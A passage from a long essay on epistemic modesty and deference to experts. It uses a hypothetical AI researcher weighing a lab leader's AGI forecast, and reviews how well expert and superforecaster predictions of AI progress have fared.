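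In 2013 the Bank of Japan changed course under a new governor and began to create much more money. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP (its output adjusted for inflation) had been falling before the change and immediately grew by 2.3% after it. He presented this as a rare case where a government had tried the policy he favoured and the result had shown he was right.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards, and only a weak effect on employment. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) reports that the Bank tried and failed to reach its target of 2% inflation from 2013 to 2022.

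Barnett doesn't claim that creating more money was wrong, and he doesn't strongly disagree with Sumner's general view. Sumner replied to the post that he still believed the new policy had helped, but thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Since inflation stayed low, one could also argue that the Bank never went far enough to test what Yudkowsky wanted.

So the Bank may have been making a mistake, and its incentives may explain why. But the example was also supposed to show that a careful outsider can recognise such mistakes with confidence, and Yudkowsky misread the figures he thought had vindicated him. The example is also a poor test of modesty, because a modest reader could have reached the same conclusion by following the Nobel laureates who, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, had also criticised the Bank.

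His other main example is his wife's severe winter depression. A small lightbox hadn't helped, so he spent about $600 and filled their home with 130 bright bulbs, although he could find no study of the idea. She seemed much better over the next two winters, but this was one patient with no control group. He didn't need to be confident that the bulbs would work, because $600 was a small amount to risk for a chance of relieving her depression. Someone modest about their own judgement could have bought them for the same reason.

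### Is humility applied selectively?

Yudkowsky accuses people of demanding humility only when it suits them. He once asked a defender of such humility why he didn't believe in God, given that most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky then asked why, if the man could dismiss the majority's view on God, someone else couldn't dismiss physicists' views on quantum mechanics.

Lewis responds to a similar challenge from the researcher Carl Shulman by putting the probability that God exists at 10%, that cold fusion is real at 1 in 100,000, and that extrasensory perception is real at 1 in a million. To reach 10%, he gives less weight to most believers, because they didn't form their belief independently, and to philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to enter that field. He gives more weight to intelligent and well-informed people, who are more often atheists.

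That is a much better answer than "just no". But a believer could dispute every step, and might say that most philosophers of religion believe in God because they have studied the arguments. Lewis admits that such adjustments leave room for fudging. His method still relies on personal judgement, but applies much of it to who is worth listening to rather than to the question about God.

Yudkowsky also tries to reconstruct the exact rule behind modesty. Under this rule, you must estimate your reliability from a broad description, such as "someone who thinks they reason well", because cranks would say the same about themselves. He objects that people who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams, by this rule you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. This is a good objection, but Lewis doesn't hold that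 rule. He lets you count anything that really distinguishes you from other people, including your training and your record, provided it also distinguishes you from the experts you want to overrule.

Yudkowsky's complaint about double standards is harder to dismiss. He often hears people call the ambitious overconfident, but hardly ever hears them call someone underconfident for doing worse than their record would predict, though both are errors of calibration. In the same way, modesty should apply to the leader as well as the researcher. Lewis says that even the world's greatest authority should defer a little to lesser experts, and more if the authority is an outlier. If most of the field were at 30%, the leader would have to move further than the researcher. Asking only the researcher to be humble therefore defends the leader's rank rather than applying Lewis's principle.

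### Status and the fear of failing

Yudkowsky suggests two emotional reasons why modesty appeals to people, even if it is mistaken. One is anxious underconfidence, which makes people avoid anything they might fail at. He once spoke to someone who liked physics but had chosen to train as a nurse because nursing was sure to work out. The other is a dislike of people who claim more status than they have. To people who feel this dislike, an amateur with a new treatment for depression may seem impudent as well as probably wrong.

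He is careful to give this explanation after his arguments, since an idea can be true even if people believe it for bad reasons. It is also easy to explain the opposite view this way, because people often admire confidence and enjoy being the one person who saw what the experts missed. Neither explanation helps to decide between 10% and 80%. The researcher can still use both explanations to check herself, for instance by asking whether she would find the leader's reasons as impressive if a first-year student had given them.

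### Does Lewis slide from a weak claim to a strong one?

By Yudkowsky's account, a young researcher named Leopold Aschenbrenner once asked him why he wasn't moving his forecast towards those of all the smart people who expected AGI much later than he did. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't consider them his epistemic peers, and Aschenbrenner walked away in contempt. Whether modesty favours early or late dates depends on whose views you defer to. It favoured later dates then, but would favour earlier ones for a researcher surrounded by people who are 80% confident that AGI will come soon.

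The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses this exchange to accuse defenders of modesty of arguing for a weak claim and then behaving as if they had established a strong one. The weak claim, which he accepts, is that other people's opinions are evidence. The strong claim is that you can't give your own view more weight than theirs, or disagree much with an expert consensus, unless you can name specific information that they lack. Anyone who does so without naming any is supposedly claiming high status and calling the experts stupid.

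Lewis states his strong thesis at the beginning of his essay, calls the weaker one almost inarguable, and says that he is defending "something much stronger". He also distinguishes expertise from status, saying explicitly that his complaint is about people who are overconfident and know too little, not people who fail to defer to their betters. The weak point in his argument is the step from Adam and Beatrice, who are equals by definition, to real experts. He argues for that step, but a reader can accept the symmetry argument and still deny that a particular group of experts are their peers.

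Mowshowitz's positive argument is more troubling for Lewis. Once you have thought hard about a claim, and about why a smart person believes it, that person's belief can stop being evidence for it. If the researcher understands the leader's reasons and sees that they are bad, she doesn't need to count the fact that they persuaded him as further evidence. Lewis would answer that she may have misjudged the reasons, like the student in the minimum wage example.

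Both points can go into the same calculation. Suppose the researcher thinks that, if the leader's reasons are good, he would say 80% in 80% of the cases where AGI is coming by the end of 2031 and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. If they are bad, he would say it half the time in either case. She starts at 10%, reads his reasons before she hears his number, and then hears him say 80%:

| Her credence that his reasons are good | Likelihood ratio of his 80% | Her new credence |
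|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

Mowshowitz is right that the researcher can end up close to where she started. But to do so, she must be fairly sure she hasn't misunderstood the leader's reasons, and people who misunderstand usually don't know it. She would have better reason to be confident if she could explain the leader's argument in a way he accepts and then show him where it fails.

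Mowshowitz also argues that you can know an estimate is too high or too low even if you couldn't have produced one as accurate yourself. For example, you could correct Alice's 75% forecasts to 70% without knowing much about the weather.

### You have to choose your peers first

A researcher who wants to be modest must first decide whose opinions count. Suppose she starts at 10% and follows Lewis's rule, giving herself one vote. Five heads of AI companies say 80%, and five economists who study long-run growth say 10%. She ends at 68% if she counts only the company heads as her peers, 10% if she counts only the economists, and 42% if she counts all ten, so her choice of experts affects the result far more than her own vote does.

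Lewis agrees that there is "no pure outside view", and that people need some judgement of their own to get started. He compares this to scientific instruments, which we now trust more than our senses, although we needed our senses to build them. He also gives an example where it is hard to choose which experts to trust. In the early 1940s, someone might have asked whether bombs would soon become thousands of times more powerful. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. You had to understand something about the question to know that the physicists were the right people to ask.

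He suggests watching which group changes its mind when the two talk, or what a third party with access to both decides. Another option is to judge for yourself how the considerations fit together, but rely on the experts for how much each one matters. These are sensible suggestions, but they all require work on the question itself. For AGI, the researcher would have to decide whether the date depends mainly on algorithms, investment or how quickly companies adopt new technology, which is a large part of what she and the leader disagree about.

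In March 2026 a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong described getting stuck at this point. So many clever people had already thought about AGI timelines that the writer felt unable to improve on their forecasts, or even to choose between them. Half joking, the writer considered assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around whichever timeline came up.

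The writer later rejected the idea after realising that choosing which experts to trust already requires judgement. You might defer to people with good forecasting records because you prioritise calibration, or to the heads of laboratories because you prioritise inside information. Someone who defers blindly also adds nothing to what the group knows. The writer decided to spend less time wondering whom to trust and more time learning about AI.

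This is good advice for someone starting out, but the die is not an argument against Lewis, who would have averaged the forecasts. If you toss a coin to choose between the leader's 80% and the researcher's 10%, your expected squared error is 0.1225 higher than if you had said 45%, whether or not AGI arrives in time. So if you can't tell which forecaster is better, it is better to average their forecasts than to pick one at random.

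### What would show who is right?

The two sides have much in common. Neither would try to outguess the stock market, and both think that an important subject can lack real experts. In Lewis's example, public health specialists know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine alone. Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use them to correct a real fault tend to overcorrect.

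Whether anyone can pick the right occasions to overrule experts is partly an empirical question. Lewis says that the best contrarians he knows of, like venture capitalists, are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else. Both rely on impressions, and people remember mavericks who were proved right much better than those who weren't.

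Being wrong more often than not isn't necessarily a failure, though. Suppose a contrarian picks out claims that experts consider 5% likely, and 30% of them turn out to be true. The Brier score, on which lower is better, depends on how confident the contrarian was:

| Who | Credence in each claim | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 0.27 |
| Cautious contrarian | 30% | 0.21 |
| Bold contrarian | 90% | 0.57 |

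The cautious contrarian beats the experts while thinking that they are probably right about each claim, whereas the bold one, who has found the same claims, does far worse than the experts. A fair test would therefore need people to record probabilities before anyone knew the answers. It should also include a prediction of where the experts will fail. If Yudkowsky is right, dissenters should do best in fields where nobody gains from correcting a mistake, and should have little or no advantage in fields where many people do.

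Lewis has a quicker test for a single argument. The contrarian and a sceptic each predict whether reading it will change an expert's mind, and whoever is wrong pays the expert's fee. The researcher could try this with her unpublished results and a few specialists who don't work for the leader. If they move a long way towards 10%, even Lewis would say her evidence was as strong as she thought. If they don't, he would tell her to trust the evidence less, while Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz would first want to know whether the specialists had a good answer to it.

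## How can a non-expert tell whose probabilities to trust?

Lewis's test only works if the specialists who read the argument are worth listening to, and someone outside the field has to find them first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and knows too little to say who is right. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice can still use:

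- the arguments each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including any qualifications they have awarded;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use this kind of evidence, but thinks they can use it only to extend their trust from people they already trust to new people. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will probably use it to find more of them. The researcher is better placed than Goldman's novice because she can check much of what the leader says about AI. But she may be a novice about chip factories or economic growth, which his 80% also depends on.

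### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can check it and exoteric if outsiders can. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so a novice usually can't follow the argument to its conclusion, but he can watch how a debate goes. If one speaker has a reply to every point and the other never answers her replies, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, fluent replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

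Levy thinks judging experts by how well they argue doesn't help in the disputes where people need help most. Paid advocates for an industry can also have an answer to everything, and a well-prepared debater will usually look better than a scientist who speaks badly.

The researcher can judge whether the leader's replies are any good. If a sceptic says that the answers to a test leaked into a system's training data, and the leader says his team removed them, she knows what to ask about their method. Within machine learning, the arguments are probably the best evidence she has. When the leader and an economist argue about investment, she is a non-expert again and can only watch who has an answer.

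### Counting experts and checking their credentials

A large majority can be weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence. A colleague who sometimes disagrees with the leader also adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right.

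Outsiders find it hard to judge when experts rely on each other too much, because that requires knowing the field well. Levy points out that good scientists rely on one another all the time, as when a biologist uses evolutionary theory without having tested it herself. Climate contrarians take advantage of outsiders' difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink. The researcher can at least ask her colleagues whether they worked out their own AGI timelines or took them from someone else.

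Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university gives a doctorate to people who have mastered what its staff consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that the leader understands how to train models. It is much weaker evidence that his AGI forecast is accurate, since no examiner knew the right answer. You could ask someone who assesses forecasters instead, but as Levy notes, you would then have to decide which assessors to trust.

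### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with only 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. But a reader who can't tell how much of it bias explains should still give less weight to a favourable study if a drug company paid for it.

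A statement against someone's interests is usually better evidence than one that serves them. Suppose the leader runs a company that benefits from excitement about AI. The researcher thinks there is a 90% chance he would predict AGI by the end of 2031 if it were coming by then, and a 60% chance he would predict it if it weren't. His prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises her probability from 10% to 14%. If he had said that AGI *wasn't* coming by then, the ratio would have been 4 in the other direction, and her probability would have fallen to about 3%.

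An expert's interests are fairly easy to find out about, so people tend to use them against whichever expert they already dislike. Guerrero asks what we should do when all the experts may be biased, or when we don't know which ones are, and suggests that this is often our situation. A sceptical professor may have spent a career on a rival approach to AI. The researcher herself may have a five-year project that would be worthless if AGI came early. Experts with no money at stake can be biased too. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

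Biases that a whole field shares are harder to notice. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they all need funding. Asking a second expert from the same field wouldn't reveal the exaggeration. The researcher might notice it if her colleagues sound more doubtful over lunch than in their grant applications.

### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Novices can therefore check an expert's predictions afterwards without becoming experts themselves. He adds that experts often choose from a huge number of possible answers, so a doctor who keeps finding the right medicine among thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

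Yes-or-no predictions are easy to get right by luck. If 1,000 commentators guess the answers to five questions, each with a 50% chance of being right, about 31 of them will get all five, and journalists are more likely to interview those 31 than the rest. So the researcher should ask for all of the leader's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record, and no expert has one on AGI's arrival. The leader may have a track record on smaller questions about AI progress, but the researcher then has to decide how much weight to give it when judging the leader's probabilities for AGI's arrival.

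### When does practice produce expertise?

Years of experience don't always make people better at something. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters who made good decisions within seconds. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions:

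- the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen;
- the person must have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions, and some of them could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at recognising favourable bets.

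Weather forecasters see similar conditions hundreds of times and find out the next day whether they were right. Even so, they are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

A forecast of AGI's arrival meets neither condition well. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has learned which signs come first, and a forecaster who is wrong about 2031 may not find out for years. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasts are close to impossible. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. AGI may be somewhat easier to forecast, since some factors, such as spending on chips, can follow a fairly steady trend, but no past case shows how much spending is enough.

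The leader's expertise is probably fractionated too. He has seen many training runs and learns within weeks or months whether he was right about each one, so his sense of how the next will turn out may be excellent. The same experience can make him too confident about 2031. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and then feel just as sure about long-term ones. They warn that confidence depends more on whether someone's information is consistent than on its quality, so ten weak reports that repeat each other can make a person very sure.

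Feedback can also be misleading. They describe a doctor in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if a leader predicts what his own laboratory will achieve and then moves staff to make it happen, his success is weak evidence that he can predict things he doesn't control.

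All of this applies to intuition, but a forecast from an explicit calculation can be good even if its author has had no feedback, provided someone can check the steps. The researcher should therefore give little weight to the leader's intuition about the date and more to any model he can show her. Where clues are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in 8. But people need many similar past cases to build such a formula, and there are none for AGI.

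### Which field does AGI's arrival belong to?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found that it was false. Ballantyne (2018) calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. He thinks this happens most easily with hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, geologists, palaeontologists and climate scientists can all help explain the extinction that killed the dinosaurs.

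AGI's arrival is clearly a hybridized question, one that takes expertise from several fields to answer. Machine learning researchers know how quickly the systems are improving and why. Economists can judge whether investment is likely to keep growing, and historians of technology know how earlier predictions of rapid change turned out. Professional forecasters may know none of this in detail, but they have practice in turning mixed evidence into probabilities. In a comment under Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller adds cognitive science, electrical engineering and even intellectual property law to the relevant fields. Almost anyone who answers the question confidently is therefore trespassing in some field where they lack expertise.

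Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that your own evidence settles the question, and that your skills carry over. He thinks they rarely work. Psychologists have found that skills often fail to transfer to unfamiliar problems, or transfer when they shouldn't. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters of the children answered with a number. An AI researcher used to extending trend lines could make a less obvious mistake of the same kind.

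One remedy is to work with people from the other fields. Another, which Ballantyne mentions in a footnote, is to make conditional claims. Suppose the leader gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 if investment keeps growing and 20% if it doesn't. To reach 80% overall, he must think investment has about an 86% chance of continuing to grow. If the economists whom the researcher trusts put that chance at 50%, she can accept everything he says about AI and still arrive at only 55% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2). Replacing his estimate for investment with theirs is probably the most useful thing she can do with a forecast that crosses fields, but she can do it only if he gives her both conditional probabilities.

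*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record when the witness is trespassing. But in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post responding to Ballantyne, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Experts in a field can claim a question without being good at answering it. The two conditions for skilled intuition are therefore a better guide than someone's department.

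### Experts who believed it before they started

People often enter a field because they already believe its central claim, which is one reason Lewis gave less weight to philosophers of religion. Emrik, also commenting under Clarke's post, notes that few people would become string theorists unless they thought string theory was promising. Emrik cites a survey in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all the philosophers who answered.

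For selection alone to explain that difference, theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion, which is the ratio of the odds of theism in the two groups (7 to 3 and 4 to 21). The survey can't show whether they are, or whether some people became theists by studying the arguments.

The same process could make AI researchers' average forecast much higher without anyone learning anything. Suppose 1,000 equally able students consider a career in AI research, and those who expect AGI soon are ten times as likely to choose it:

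| Credence in AGI by the end of 2031 | Students who consider the career | Students who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 800 | 40 |
| Average credence | 24% | 60% |

If half of the 40 sceptics later get bored and leave, the average rises to 68%. A journalist who surveyed the field would find that most researchers expected AGI by the end of 2031, although none of them had changed their mind since they were students.

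Changes of mind are therefore more informative than the average. If 20 of the 40 sceptics had moved to 80% after a few years of research, and only 5 of the 100 optimists had moved to 10%, the work would seem to be persuading people. The sceptics might also have given in to social pressure, so it helps to ask why they changed their minds. The researcher can ask her colleagues what they believed before they joined, while an outsider may have to rely on old interviews.

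Selection doesn't show that the field's average is too high. Correcting for selection in the example would only return the researcher to 24%, the average of students who hadn't yet studied the subject. Other fields have the same problem. People who expect AI to matter very little may be more likely to become economists or historians, so the averages in those fields could be too low.

### Checking the leader directly

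The researcher can also test the leader's judgement before 2031. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Tsvi's sequel to the essay on graceful deference, mentions spot checks as a way to choose whom to trust. You take a sample of the expert's claims that you can verify and see how many are right.

Suppose the researcher thinks the leader is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of his factual claims correct, or careless, with 70% correct. She checks ten claims chosen at random. If all ten are right, she should be about 95% sure that he is careful. If one is wrong, she should be 72% sure, and if two are wrong, only 24%. She can learn a lot from ten claims, as long as he doesn't choose them and she doesn't just pick the ones that look suspicious. Someone who can't follow the research can still check dates, quotations and whether a source supports the claim. But a person can get every fact right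 and still draw a bad conclusion, so after the random sample she should also check the claims that the 80% depends on most.

She can also ask what would change his mind. Suppose he says there is a 20% chance that the next large training run will disappoint, and that if it does, his credence will fall from 80% to 50%. A good result should then raise it to 87.5%, because his possible later credences, weighted by how likely he thinks each is, must average 80%. If he says a good result would leave him at 80%, his numbers are inconsistent. Even a novice can use this check because, as Ballantyne notes, recognizing that someone is contradicting himself may not require expertise in the field. When the results come in, she can also check whether he changes his estimate as he said he would. If he can't think of anything that would lower his estimate, it probably doesn't depend much on the evidence.

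Tsvi suggests asking yourself what would make you stop deferring to an expert. Good reasons would include visible errors in their main argument and a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. It is better to decide this before you have an incentive to excuse them.

Finally, the researcher can ask the leader to make the best case for 10%, and then ask people who hold that view whether he stated their case accurately. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as when AGI will arrive, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. The leader's critics can check his answers to the secondary questions before anyone can check his answer to the primary one.

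Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and takes two minutes to write down why. The leader could imagine that it is January 2032 and AGI hasn't arrived. If he leaves out the obstacles that the researcher considers most serious, he probably hasn't allowed for them in his 80%. If he includes them and has good reasons for thinking they won't matter, she should move her estimate towards his. A novice would learn less from this, because a clever advocate can describe objections well without having taken them seriously, and a novice may not know enough about the field to judge his answers to them.

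## How well have experts forecast AI progress?

Nobody has a track record on AGI's arrival, but people have been forecasting smaller steps in AI for at least a decade, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Experts and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests, though some people have overestimated it. It is less clear what these errors imply about when AGI will arrive, because people who disagree by decades about AGI can be about equally accurate in forecasting a single year of progress.

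### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s Tetlock, whose study Kahneman and Klein cite, noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he wondered what the word "expert" meant in that case (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and spent about two decades checking them. He published the results in 2005. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue, were more accurate than either group.

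The experts in the study clearly beat students who had read only a short briefing, so it didn't show that experts know nothing about the future, although people often cite it as proof of that. Some experts were also consistently better than others. Tetlock called the better ones foxes, because they combined many ideas and changed their minds readily. Hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big theory, did worse, especially on long-range questions in their own subjects. The study also provides little evidence about whether engineers can forecast their own technology.

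Tetlock and his colleagues later ran tournaments in which a small group, called superforecasters, kept beating everyone else. According to a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which wouldn't, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but the end of 2031 is more than 1,800 days away.

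### How soon do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers emailed everyone whose address they could find and offered each person $50, and 15% of those they reached replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so the survey somewhat under-represents the field's leading figures.

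The researchers answered one of two questions about human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions ask what will be feasible, not what companies will actually adopt. The combined forecasts were:

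| Milestone | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 50% chance by (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is very odd. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a consistent person should expect the two milestones at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that, before answering the question about jobs, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they would otherwise have missed, or it may have led them to give the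 hardest jobs too much weight.

The way researchers are asked also affects their forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of them for the years by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It gave the other half fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among those asked for years, and after 34 among those asked for probabilities. The headline date would have been 2040 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, or 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

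These framing effects are a reason to distrust any single date from a survey. The researcher's 10% for AGI by the end of 2031 looks a little low next to the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which is about 18% by then if the probability rises evenly between 2027 and 2047. But it looks a little high next to the forecast for full automation of labour, which doesn't reach 10% until 2037. The leader's 80% is far above both. The researcher could ask him for both a probability for 2031 and the year by which he would give AGI an 80% chance. If his answers differed by several years, she would know not to take the exact figure too seriously.

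Changes over time are more informative, provided the questions stay the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In a survey published in September 2026, it moved again, from 2047 to 2042. But AI Impacts notes that individual researchers disagreed widely. It fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves, so few researchers may hold the resulting forecast.

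The surveys show what researchers believe, not how accurate their forecasts are. Grace and colleagues warn that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Of 18 smaller milestones in the 2016 survey, later participants expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 participants had expected, and only 3 to come sooner.

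### Forecasts that have already resolved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them were about AI. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerned gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

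| Result | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, together they would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But AI systems improved faster than people expected, which probably explains all four. They should therefore count as not much more than one result, which would favour the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4.

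Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, much as in Tetlock's original study. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly, which helps such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, as Gregory Lewis's argument about crowds would suggest.

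The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So a general tendency to underestimate technological progress doesn't explain their errors about AI.

The Institute has since set up a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they had time to think about their answers. In late 2025 the Institute asked them how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score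 to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

This looks like a mistake of about five years, but the test is very small. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in 20. Such a score becomes more likely when companies test many systems and people report the best result. The Institute also notes that the problems change over time and that scores on later sets may be lower, although the question will resolve at 33% or more.

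AI systems nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts within weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. When a new survey of the panel opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

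People who expect AGI soon have done better on some of these questions. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people, mostly readers who had found the survey through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

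| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
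| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were roughly right about the benchmarks, though their predictions were a little low on average. They did much worse on revenue, which ended the year at nearly twice what they expected, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

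In an older set of forecasts, the errors also varied with the kind of question. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people predict events and receive scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions, out of 111, that had resolved by June 2023. Most of the forecasts were better than chance, though they scored much worse than forecasts on similar questions about other subjects. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would therefore have made the forecasts about computing power worse.

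### AI 2027: first too fast, then too slow

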